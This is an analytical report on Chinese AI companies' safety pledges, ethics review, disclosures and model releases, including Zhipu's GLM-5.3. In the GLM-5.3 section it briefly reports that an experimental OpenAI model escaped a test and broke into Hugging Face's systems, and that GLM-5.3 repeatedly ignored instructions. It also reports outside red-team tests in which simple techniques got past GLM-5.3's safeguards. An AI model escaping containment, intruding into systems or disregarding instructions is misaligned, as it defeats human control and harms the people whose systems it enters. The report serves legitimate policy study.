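The wording of Commitment VI is the most relevant to whether companies treat ethics and frontier safety as one compliance function. In 2024 the companies promised to assess risks in new applications such as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots and other machines. These risks include "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements".

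The sentence puts both an ethics concern and a frontier safety concern under *anquan*. A company that took it literally would have its safety researchers study both whether an AI agent discriminates and whether people could stop it. The 2026 rules on ethics review also include both fairness and controllability. For a while, the pledge and the developing law covered much the same problems.

This is still weak evidence for a single function. The sentence commits companies to do research but not to act on the results. "Uncontrollable elements" could refer to a warehouse robot that ignores a stop signal as easily as to a model that copies itself to other computers. The pledge's Chinese and English headings both place the subject under frontier research, well away from the commitment on how a company should organise its safety team.

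The 2025 revision dropped the sentence. It instead commits companies to strengthen their assessment of misuse and prevent "potential risks of their abuse in high-risk scenarios". CAICT presented this as an addition on preventing frontier risks, and AI Frontiers also found slightly more emphasis on them. Those descriptions are accurate for misuse, which includes help with weapons and cyberattacks, although the text names neither. But the revision is a step back on loss of control, which the new text does not mention.

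CAICT did not explain the deletion. The industry ministry published its draft rules on AI ethics review in August 2025, so the drafters may have left bias to those rules. But that draft also covered misuse, so avoiding overlap can't be the whole explanation.

The pledge gained a promise on misuse in July 2025, but the final ethics rules of March 2026 dropped the requirement to assess it. The 2025 pledge omits bias and loss of control, while a company that relied only on the ethics rules could miss weapons and cyberattacks. Companies would need both documents to cover all these risks, which makes them more likely to keep two separate lists and perhaps to have two separate teams.

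However, neither text requires that separation. Commitment I calls for "safety teams or organizational structures", so a company could name its existing ethics committee as the structure, as long as specialists carried out the risk assessments. The pledge doesn't mention ethics committees. The word *lunli* (ethics) does not appear in the 2025 Chinese text, though "AI for good" does.

State standard-setters have been more willing to combine ethics and safety. In May 2026 the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 issued "Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0", which cover the development, provision and use of AI applications, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). The committee described them as a principles-based reference document, so companies can choose whether to follow them.

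### Who signed, and who had an ethics committee

The 17 signatories of the AIIA Commitments include most of China's best-known AI companies:

- the internet companies Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu and Tencent, and ByteDance's subsidiary Volcano Engine;
- the computer-vision companies SenseTime and Megvii;
- the model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI;
- Huawei, the speech technology company iFlytek, the business software company Fourth Paradigm and the internet security company 360;
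- the state-owned operator China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom.

Moonshot is on neither this list nor the Seoul list, despite its chief executive's early interest in frontier risks. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are on both. The other 14 companies on this list have not promised in either text to stop at a threshold.

The list of signatories names Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud services subsidiary, but not ByteDance itself or Seed, the separate ByteDance team that develops the models. It is therefore unclear whether the pledge covers the people who train the models or only those who sell access to them.

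SenseTime and Megvii had announced ethics committees years before they signed. Tencent and Zhipu describe theirs in reports on 2025, so it is unclear whether the committees existed in December 2024. There is too little evidence to tell whether the remaining signatories had committees, but most of the 17 should have had one when they signed, because the law already required one for sensitive AI research.

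Those companies therefore voluntarily pledged to set up a safety team about a year after they became legally required to set up an ethics committee. CAICT left each company to decide how the two should relate, though it could have used the pledge to connect them, for example by asking the committee to review the red team's results.

### Singer's case for convergence

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) makes the best-known argument that the AIIA Commitments bring Chinese companies closer to Western ones. Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, concluded from the shared content and wording that the Seoul Commitments had directly inspired the Chinese text.

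Singer also argued that the timing fits a pattern, since China often launches its own version of an idea before joining an international agreement, because a policy lasts longer at home if it has Chinese roots. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the November 2023 statement on AI risk from the first AI safety summit. On this view, the AIIA Commitments could prepare companies to sign the Seoul Commitments.

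The textual argument is convincing because the two sets of commitments cover the same topics. Seoul signatories promise to report on a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and AIIA signatories promise to explain its "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both texts end a list of duties with a promise to use AI on society's great challenges. A translator could have borrowed an English phrase, but is unlikely to have introduced the shared topics.

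Most of these parallels, though, are with one introductory paragraph of the Seoul text, which lists existing good practice such as red-teaming and cybersecurity. The AIIA text has no equivalent of the numbered paragraphs on thresholds and halting, which made the Seoul Commitments new. Singer acknowledged that the Seoul Commitments are fundamentally about red lines and the Chinese ones are not. Singer attributed this difference to Beijing wanting AI to help the economy and not wanting to look heavy-handed after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

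If Singer is right that the drafters modeled the pledges on the Seoul text, they had seen its thresholds and left them out. CAICT knew how such limits worked. Concordia AI reports that CAICT referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, two of the best-known safety frameworks, when it followed up with the signatories. The omission looks deliberate, and it is more significant if the drafters followed the Seoul text closely.

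Only the Seoul text mentions severe threats. The AIIA's red-teaming commitment concentrates on general abilities and ordinary uses. Singer's article overstates the similarity on this point by describing both pledges as promising red-teaming "to identify severe threats".

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) offers a less hopeful reading, in which "safety" in the pledge mostly means the same thing as in the state's content rules. In March 2025 the internet regulator released standards that require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories had contributed to the standards, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so they knew this definition of safety when they signed.

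That history doesn't prove the companies meant the same thing in both documents. The AIIA text doesn't mention socialist values or political content, and its promises on data poisoning and penetration tests concern ordinary computer security. A company can also use *anquan* for censorship in one document and for dangerous capabilities in another.

China Media Project's argument is stronger as a warning about compliance. In the standards, red-teaming means asking a model a series of questions and checking that the answers are "safe". A signatory could run the political and content tests it already needs for launch and report them as the red-teaming it promised in Commitment II. The pledge's vague wording would make it difficult to object.

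In an article published on 28 January 2025, Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul Commitments in Paris. MiniMax and 01.AI joined ten days later, but Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent did not. Most signatories of the Chinese pledge did not join the international one at that summit.

### Whether the pledges foreshadow law

Singer also predicted that the AIIA Commitments could foreshadow regulation. MIIT backs both CAICT and the alliance, and Singer argued that the alliance's work in 2019 and 2020, including the Joint Pledge, had laid the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

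The draft Joint Pledge does not mention either technology, so the evidence for that link must come mainly from the recommendations of the alliance's working groups. Ethics review fits Singer's pattern better. The alliance called for ethical reviews in May 2019, and they became a legal duty in December 2023. The alliance may not have caused this. The Party and the cabinet had issued a policy on science ethics in between, and the science ministry, not MIIT, led the work. Still, the case shows that a vague promise in an industry pledge can become law within five years.

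The 2024 pledge has not yet had the same success. The ethics rules of March 2026 came 15 months after the pledge and contain no thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, CAICT wrote that industry urgently needed a comprehensive framework for action, which suggests that it did not consider the pledges enough.

The state seems more likely to take up testing than any other part of the pledge. Chen (2026) reported in July 2026, in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, that the authorities had begun building a safety benchmark for AI models to address risks including data leaks and hallucinations (confident but false answers). The benchmark resembles the alliance's version of Commitment II, which emphasises reliability in ordinary use. A wider AI law could go further. The cabinet's legislative plan for 2026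 called for faster work on laws for the healthy development of AI, according to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

With AI agents, government guidelines came before industry pledges, the reverse of the order Singer described. The internet regulator and other agencies issued the guidelines in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports. In July, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies signed a pledge on personal information, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). On 4 November, CAICT and 19 other organisations released a broader Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development, which 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) describes as carrying out the guidelines' call for stronger industry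 self-discipline.

The November convention restores some of what the 2025 revision removed. Its founders promise to monitor agents, control their behaviour and build circuit breakers for when something goes wrong. Science and Technology Daily's *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) lists the dangers as unauthorised actions, privacy leaks and loss of control over an agent's behaviour. In a separate clause on ethics, the founders promise to keep agents within the law and public morals and to oppose their use for algorithmic exploitation, according to 第一财经's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共同抵制利用智能体实施算法压榨、黑灰产等行为* (2026).

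A circuit breaker is a narrower safeguard than the duty to halt in the Seoul Commitments. It stops an agent that is already misbehaving, while Seoul signatories promise not to build or release a model that is too dangerous. The founders named in press reports include Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, but not DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot or 01.AI.

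## What the signatories disclosed afterwards

None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul Commitments is known to have published the safety framework it promised. The AIIA's pledge was less demanding. In July 2025, 18 of its signatories told CAICT how they were carrying it out, but the public saw only generic summaries of their answers. The closest thing to a framework is a policy on severe risks that DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul Commitments, published on 3 December 2026. DeepSeek's ethics committee may have a role in the policy.

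### The missing Seoul frameworks

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks which Seoul signatories have published a framework. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies that had done so, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and South Korea's NAVER. None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published a framework, compared with 12 of the 17 from other countries. The non-Chinese signatories without one included Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute.

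MiniMax and 01.AI signed only days before their frameworks were due, but neither had published one even ten months later. Nvidia and Magic AI, which signed at the same time, both had frameworks by then.

Records conflict on whether Zhipu has published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety, recorded in November 2025 that Zhipu had published a framework and was still putting it into practice. The institute based similar entries for Anthropic and xAI on the companies' own survey answers, so Zhipu's entry probably came from Zhipu. The institute's next full report, *AI Safety Index* (2025), placed Zhipu in a group of companies with major gaps in their safety frameworks. *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Zhipu had "no published framework".

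The later finding agrees with METR's list, and Zhipu had answered the institute's survey again, so it could have pointed to a document. The November entry was probably a mistake, or Zhipu was counting internal rules as a framework. Either way, Zhipu was almost 16 months past the Paris deadline in June 2026. METR's list is the latest evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI, because the institute doesn't grade them. If either has published a framework since, it has attracted little notice.

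Zhipu has disclosed more than the other two. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that July, it said that the released version of its flagship model was the one that had gone through the final safety evaluations. This matters because later training can change what a model will do. But Zhipu chose this answer from a list, and it gave no details of what the evaluations measured. The same answer can also cover quite different practices. OpenAI chose it too, but added that it had run its tests on an earlier version and then confirmed the automated results on the final one.

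In August 2026 Zhipu publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the downloadable weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Zhipu wanted to test and strengthen its controls first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Zhipu also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities found in open-source software. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay.

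That announcement is better evidence of caution than most policy documents, but it does not replace a framework. A framework would commit Zhipu, before its next model exists, to delaying release at one stated level of hacking ability and cancelling it at a higher one. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Zhipu followed a rule or guessed when it settled on two weeks.

Neither the filing tests nor the 2026 ethics rules set a limit on a model's dangerous abilities. This weakens the argument a Chinese company might make that its regulators already decide what is safe enough to launch. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also criticized relying entirely on government guidance, calling it "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

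A company that publishes a framework can still behave badly. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, and that published frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. But critics can at least compare what such a company did with what it wrote, which they can't do with Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI.

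### What a full framework contains

A Chinese template for such a document has existed since July 2025, when Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI released their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework around the time of the World AI Conference. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls it China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose models. Concordia was describing its own work, but no Chinese company had published a competing framework.

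The framework is a guideline for any developer of general-purpose models. Its six parts are identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who is responsible for this work. Its thresholds are early warning indicators, or "yellow lines", which show that a model is getting close to a dangerous ability, and red lines, which mark the limit. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed both at the previous year's conference as part of a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in proportion to capability.

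The two organisations also showed that a developer could use the framework. In a technical report, they tested 18 leading models for signs of crossing the yellow and red lines. According to AI Frontiers, they ran tests with Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's evaluation software. A Chinese company that wanted to keep the Seoul promise therefore had a template in its own language, a worked example and free software.

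No company is known to have adopted the framework. By June 2026, Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, the three Chinese developers that the Future of Life Institute grades, had not published any framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory does not answer to customers or investors as MiniMax and Zhipu do, so it gives up little by drawing a red line. A company that sells access to its models could one day have to give up a product to stay within the same line.

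### DeepSeek's policy

In December 2026, DeepSeek posted an internal policy on "systemic risk" to its website. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the policy covers how the company assesses risks, reduces them and approves releases. DeepSeek sorts its unreleased models into three tiers, L1 to L3, and sets further requirements for the upper two.

The policy names four kinds of event, which match the risks in the Shanghai framework closely.

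| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 | DeepSeek, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Biological and chemical risks | Chemical and biological risks |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development, deception and scheming, self-replication, collusion | Loss of control |

The match doesn't show that DeepSeek copied the framework, because any developer that took severe risks seriously might arrive at a similar list, and DeepSeek's tiers are its own. The policy goes well beyond the AIIA pledge DeepSeek signed in 2024, which does not mention weapons or cyberattacks. The policy also applies to models before release, when the company can still decide not to publish the weights.

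The four events include manipulation but not bias or privacy. Manipulation is as much an ethics issue as a frontier safety issue, since the official high-risk list includes systems that sway emotions or public opinion. A DeepSeek model that was very good at changing people's minds could therefore concern both the company's ethics reviewers and the staff who assign the model's risk tier.

The people who approve releases under DeepSeek's new policy may be the same people who sit on its ethics committee. Yicai Global's keywords for the article include "Internal Review System" and "Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Ethics Committee". If that committee approves releases, DeepSeek would be the clearest case yet of a company using its ethics procedure for frontier safety. The keywords don't show that it does, and the committee might only give advice or receive reports.

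Whether the policy comes close to the Seoul standard also depends on what happens to a model rated L3, the top tier. It would if that rating could permanently stop a release, but not if it only added another signature to the approval form. The policy is evidence of how DeepSeek intends to make decisions, but it is too new to be evidence of how the company made them for the models it has already released.

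### CAICT's disclosure exercise

The AIIA's signatories had promised to disclose their safety measures. CAICT began collecting examples of these measures in March 2025, three months after the first 17 companies signed, and published the results on a website in July. By then the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin had also signed, bringing the total to 22.

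Eighteen companies took part, according to CAICT's January 2026 report, so four signatories apparently did not. CAICT doesn't name either group in the report. The companies answered under the pledge's six headings. Their answers covered the structure of their safety teams, plans for managing risk, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures.

CAICT turned this material into 43 typical practices, about seven for each commitment. Concordia AI found the summaries brief and fairly generic, with little detail about any one company. This is a serious weakness, because a summary of common practice can't show whether a particular company has kept its promise. The problem is worst for the risk baselines, where a reader can learn that companies set them, but not where DeepSeek or SenseTime set its own or what happened when a model fell short.

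No heading covers ethics review. When the companies answered, the sixth commitment still mentioned bias and "uncontrollable elements" together, so a company could have described its work on both under frontier research. But the kinds of practice CAICT lists all concern safety management and testing. A company with an active ethics committee had no obvious place to describe it, except perhaps as part of its safety team. CAICT also did not ask how ethics review and safety work were connected, so the exercise is poor evidence that companies keep them apart.

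### What individual companies have described

CAICT's January 2026 report gives examples from named companies that had signed the pledge. It doesn't present them as entries from the July exercise, but they show what sort of work CAICT considered worth copying:

- Alibaba sets compliance requirements for personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property throughout a product's life.
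- China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI risks in its infrastructure, services and applications.
- iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and the interfaces to its models, and attacks them to look for flaws such as unauthorised access.
- Tencent has a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI component for security weaknesses.
- Ant Group built a "safety fence" for its assistant Zhixiaobao, which identifies a user's intent and mood and sorts conversations by topic.

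This work is useful, but none of it measures whether a model could help someone make a weapon or could escape human control. CAICT's example of a company with proper criteria for frontier risks is OpenAI, and its examples of tests for deceptive models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Western research groups. CAICT had collected practices from 18 Chinese companies six months earlier. If one of them had described a good test of this kind, CAICT would have had good reason to use it.

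CAICT's priorities may explain part of the gap. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT ranked risks in November 2025 by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. It also observed that Chinese safety tests concentrate on domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks. Companies that reported to CAICT could reasonably have concluded that it was more interested in data leaks.

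DeepSeek's earlier disclosures were also about ordinary risks. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company's public account of how it prepares training data. DeepSeek says it filters out hate speech, pornography and violence, then uses algorithms and human reviewers to "identify and mitigate the impact of these biases on the model's values". It presents both steps as parts of one process for data quality and safety. The passage covers bias, an ethics concern, alongside content safety, and does not address dangerous capabilities.

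CAICT recommends much the same combination. It wants companies to form expert teams that cover algorithms, data and ethics, and it wants red teams to check whether a model can be led to leak information, evade ethical norms or cross legal red lines. If companies follow this advice, one team could handle both ethics and everyday safety. CAICT treats tests for deception as a further step that the industry is still exploring.

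Such a team may not be able to change a company's decisions. According to CAICT, one business department usually handles AI safety in large companies, although managing the risks also involves IT, research and legal staff. CAICT describes this as a small department trying to move a large corporation. Alibaba partly fits this description. According to the Future of Life Institute, its Qwen team handles safety in the model and its security team handles safety at company level. The institute's summary gives no role to an ethics committee.

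### Was there a second round?

The 2025 Commitments Framework has caused a dispute about DeepSeek. Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". This sounds as though companies had to renew their pledge in July 2025 and DeepSeek declined. The opposing view is that the framework was only the AIIA's plan for further work, that nobody had yet asked companies to sign it, and that DeepSeek had just taken part in the July disclosures.

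CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) contains seven commitments written as promises, and the signatories call the document "our code of conduct". CAICT's accompanying statement sets out the plan for further work.

The Framework lists no companies as signatories. It is in the name of the research institutions that make up the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), so Alibaba and Tencent are absent from it, as DeepSeek is.

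The companies that signed in 2025 signed the original December 2024 pledge. Concordia AI reports that the five new companies joined the first 17, which included DeepSeek, and CAICT still counted 22 signatories of that pledge in January 2026. The documents therefore don't support the claim that DeepSeek stayed out of a second round of signing. They also don't confirm that DeepSeek took part in the July disclosures, because CAICT's report doesn't name the 18 companies.

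The mistake matters because people could take DeepSeek's supposed absence as evidence that it was backing away from safety. A much better reason for concern was that neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba published a framework before December 2026.

### From disclosure to testing

CAICT had not checked what the companies told it. In January 2026 it still described testing as something the industry could do in future to confirm that disclosures were true and the measures worked. CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and doesn't appear set up to test models itself, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

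CAICT's known follow-up in 2026 was a round of tests, not a second set of disclosures. It invited companies to register models for assessment in June and July, and would then issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Outside testing is clearly better than a company's description of itself, but registration is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay away.

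CAICT also changed the design of its tests. Ethics was one of the three main parts of its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024. The 2025 version has five: content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier risks. Frontier risks is a new part, and ethics is no longer a separate one, though the content part may still include questions about discrimination. CAICT revised the pledge in a similar way that year, removing bias and adding misuse.

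A certificate for a model would also leave out much of what the companies promised. It could show that a chatbot refuses to write malicious code, but not whether the company has named a safety leader, given its specialised team enough staff or let anyone outside the product group delay a launch.

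## Cases that tested the principles and the pledges

A real dispute sometimes shows whether anyone at a company can delay a launch, which a certificate can't do. In 2019 and 2020, American officials and journalists accused SenseTime, Megvii, Huawei and Alibaba of developing or supplying technology to surveil ethnic minorities. In 2026, Zhipu warned that its own model GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking, held it back for two weeks and then let anyone download it. No company is known to have said that its ethics committee made a decision in any of these cases.

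### SenseTime and Megvii in Xinjiang

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime and Megvii on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell them American technology. The department accused them and other companies, including Yitu and iFlytek, of taking part in the repression and surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

Both companies objected. Megvii said there were no grounds for the listing and that Xinjiang had provided about 1% of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019. SenseTime said it obeyed the law wherever it operated and was developing a code of ethics for AI.

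Megvii's figures show that Xinjiang was a small market for the company, but they don't show what its software did there. They also leave out the rest of China, where MERICS found that several video-surveillance projects had required the ability to detect Uyghurs. SenseTime's reply that it respects the law is a weak defence against this charge, because the government accused of the abuse also makes the law.

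The evidence MERICS collected is stronger against the industry than against either company. It linked Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk to the development of software that tracks minorities, but did not show that each of them sold it to the police. MERICS was more direct about iFlytek, which it said had provided speech recognition to help police monitor communications in minority languages. State bodies encouraged work for the police in general. In 2018 CAICT, which later ran the AIIA's safety pledge, recommended using AI more vigorously in public security, including to automate censorship and monitor public opinion.

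Megvii described its ethics committee to investors in 2019, the year of the American sanctions listing, but the committee is not known to have published any finding on Xinjiang. SenseTime set up its committee in January 2020, three months after the listing. The timing suggests that the sanctions led SenseTime to set it up sooner, although the company had said in October 2019 that it was already working on an ethics code.

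A review focused on bias could have missed the problem. MERICS argues that the issue goes far beyond algorithmic bias because the government uses the technology against specific ethnic groups. A system that recognised every group equally well would pass a fairness test and be more useful to the police. Reviewers would have to ask who the customer was and what the customer wanted to do. They could ask this under the 2026 Measures' provision on human well-being, but the Measures also protect public order, so a committee could count police use as a benefit.

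### Ethnicity detection at Huawei, Megvii and Alibaba

On 8 December 2020 IPVM, an American publication that covers video surveillance, reported on a Huawei document about a test of Megvii's facial recognition on Huawei's equipment. The functions tested included a "Uyghur alarm", which would alert users when the system recognised a Uyghur face, and the document recorded that it passed. Huawei said this was only a test and that nobody had used the function in the real world. Megvii said it did not design or customise its systems to target or label ethnic groups.

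Megvii's denial is hard to reconcile with the document, since the software had to recognise ethnicity to pass the test. Huawei's reply is more plausible, but it does not explain why the company tested a function it had no plans to use.

Later that month, IPVM and the New York Times reported that Alibaba's cloud business had software that could pick out Uyghur faces in images and videos. Alibaba said that it was dismayed, that the cloud business had developed the feature only in a testing environment, and that it had removed ethnic tags from its products.

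Alibaba's reply is the best of the three because the company admitted that the feature existed and said it had changed its products. It did so only after outsiders had found the feature. If anyone inside Alibaba had objected earlier, the company did not make that public.

Huawei and Alibaba both defended themselves by distinguishing a test from a product. That excuse would be weaker now because the 2026 Measures apply to research and development. Project leaders have to describe the data, algorithms and expected users in their applications, so a committee that received an application should notice a system that labels faces by ethnicity.

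### Zhipu and GLM-5.3

Zhipu had strong commercial reasons to release its models openly. Chang reported in the South China Morning Post that the company's Hong Kong shares closed 32.8% higher on the first trading day after it launched GLM-5.2 in June 2026, though an American order suspending leading US models overseas probably contributed to the rise. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) writes that Zhipu released the model's weights under the permissive MIT licence three days after subscribers first got access.

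The gap for GLM-5.3 was two weeks. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during the last stage of training. According to Axios, Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company seems to have been surprised by how far the training went, since the card reports the largest gains in exploiting flaws, a more dangerous skill than finding them.

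Under the 2026 Measures, a project leader must report such a surprise to the ethics committee, which can suspend the work. Zhipu has not publicised any such report.

#### What Zhipu tested and published

Zhipu said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment before the release, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), but the model card contains no results from that assessment. The card compares GLM-5.3 with rival models on three cyber benchmarks, and its footnotes explain in detail how Zhipu kept the model from cheating on them. Those scores measure what the model can do for a skilled user, not how often it refuses a criminal. The card also has no figures on biological weapons or on whether the model resists human control.

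Zhipu published much more about flaws in other people's software. 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, describes Zhipu's red-team tests with more than ten security teams, including Tsinghua University, Qi An-Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The tests examined real code and found the 2,436 flaws, across 269 projects, that Zhipu lists in its public ledger. Zhipu began sending the flaws to China's national vulnerability databases so that developers could fix them.

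That work is useful to defenders, but it differs from the red-teaming in the AIIA Commitments, in which testers attack the model itself. Both count as work on *anquan*. A reader who saw only that Zhipu had worked with outside red teams on GLM-5.3 could easily believe that those teams had tested its safeguards.

#### What Zhipu held back

During the two weeks, Zhipu gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. After 28 August, anyone could download it. No account of the release mentions Zhipu permanently removing any of the model's abilities.

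The safeguards also changed with the release. 证券时报's *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, an article in the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times, describes three layers:

1. A filter outside the model recognises and blocks abusive requests.
2. A second check examines the purpose of a task while the model is working on it.
3. The model itself has learned to refuse dangerous requests.

Zhipu runs the first two on its own servers, so they protect only the version it hosts. The company said that only the third would still work once people had the weights. Zhipu also acknowledged, Axios reports, that it could not control how people modified or used the model. It therefore released the model knowing it would lose this control, and relied on the model's own ability to refuse requests.

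Outside tests suggest that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past them in most attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and keeps its weights closed, so their employer benefits from the comparison. Their estimate of the model's ability has more independent support. They cite an American government testing centre that rated GLM-5.3 above other open-weight models on cyber tasks. GLM-5.3 also produced the strongest result that the security company Irregular has so far seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, Irregular found that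 GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

Whatever Zhipu strengthened in those two weeks, then, it left the dangerous ability largely in place.

The licence adds little protection. Zhipu requires a safety review only from organisations that have an annual turnover above $10 billion and want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service, so a small criminal group would not need one. Moonshot's licence for its Kimi K3 model has a similar clause, which requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement before they use the model commercially. Zhipu's clause may have more to do with competition than with hacking.

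#### The case for releasing it

Cybersecurity defenders sometimes need a model that will handle dangerous material. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate. Hall also quotes Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Foerster says that academics studying attacks find it much harder to get special access to closed models than academics studying defence do.

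Another argument is that withholding one model would achieve little. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without the most advanced models.

These arguments justify giving defenders access better than they justify releasing the model to everyone. Zhipu's partner scheme already gave security teams the model without giving it to attackers, and the company could have extended the scheme to more teams. An attacker also needs only one unrepaired flaw, while software users may take months to install a repair. But a partner scheme would have left out many small organisations, as well as anyone who wanted to keep sensitive data on their own computers, as Hugging Face did by running GLM-5.2 itself.

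Zhipu had a commercial interest in releasing the model. By mid-September it reported that cybersecurity was the first specialised field to bring it large-scale revenue, with 100 security companies using GLM models. Officials had reasons to welcome the model too. Beijing Daily's *北京自研大模型网络安全能力实现重大突破* (2026) praised it as a major breakthrough for the city and described cyber ability as an important field of international competition. It quoted a Zhipu manager on the need for frontier models that are 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), meaning free from foreign control.

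#### The Seoul pledge

Zhipu promised in Seoul not to deploy a model if the company could not keep severe risks below its own threshold. Neither the GLM-5.3 model card nor the press accounts of the model's delay and release mention that promise.

Zhipu has published no threshold to compare the release with, so it is impossible to tell whether the release broke the pledge. The delay was consistent with the pledge, which calls for an assessment before deployment. But the pledge also calls for companies to explain how their safeguards will keep the risk acceptable. Zhipu said that two of its three safeguards would stop working but did not explain why the third would be enough.

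### Moonshot and other cases of restraint

Moonshot went further than Zhipu in one respect. It reduced the cyber capabilities of its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to the Bloomberg opinion column *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). For an open model, reducing a capability is a better safeguard than adding a filter, because the capability stays reduced when somebody else runs the model. A determined user could still restore some of it with further training.

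The reduction does not seem to have ruined the product. Moonshot launched the model on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Willison reports that Moonshot's own benchmarks put it about level with leading American models. Thorbecke's column doesn't explain how Moonshot reduced the ability, by how much or who made the decision, so the case is promising but the evidence is limited. It came a few weeks after the criticism of GLM-5.3, which may have had some influence.

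Moonshot reportedly weakened a dangerous ability in its model, although it had signed neither pledge. Zhipu had signed both and released its model with the ability intact. Two companies are too few to show that pledges make no difference, but a company can evidently show restraint without signing one.

Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro up to 12 days after launching the model, a delay almost as long as Zhipu's. A two-week delay is well within ordinary commercial practice, so Zhipu's decision was unusual only for the reason the company gave.

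Alibaba's record is harder to interpret. It declined to release the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max in May 2026 but released those of the next version, Qwen 3.8 Max, in July. According to Willison, the technology analyst Ben Thompson suggested that a speech by Xi Jinping in favour of open source may have influenced the change. Thorbecke notes that Alibaba has since kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed and added new guardrails. Alibaba may be acting out of caution, but its cloud business can also charge for access to a closed model. Withholding weights is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than removing an ability from a model it releases.

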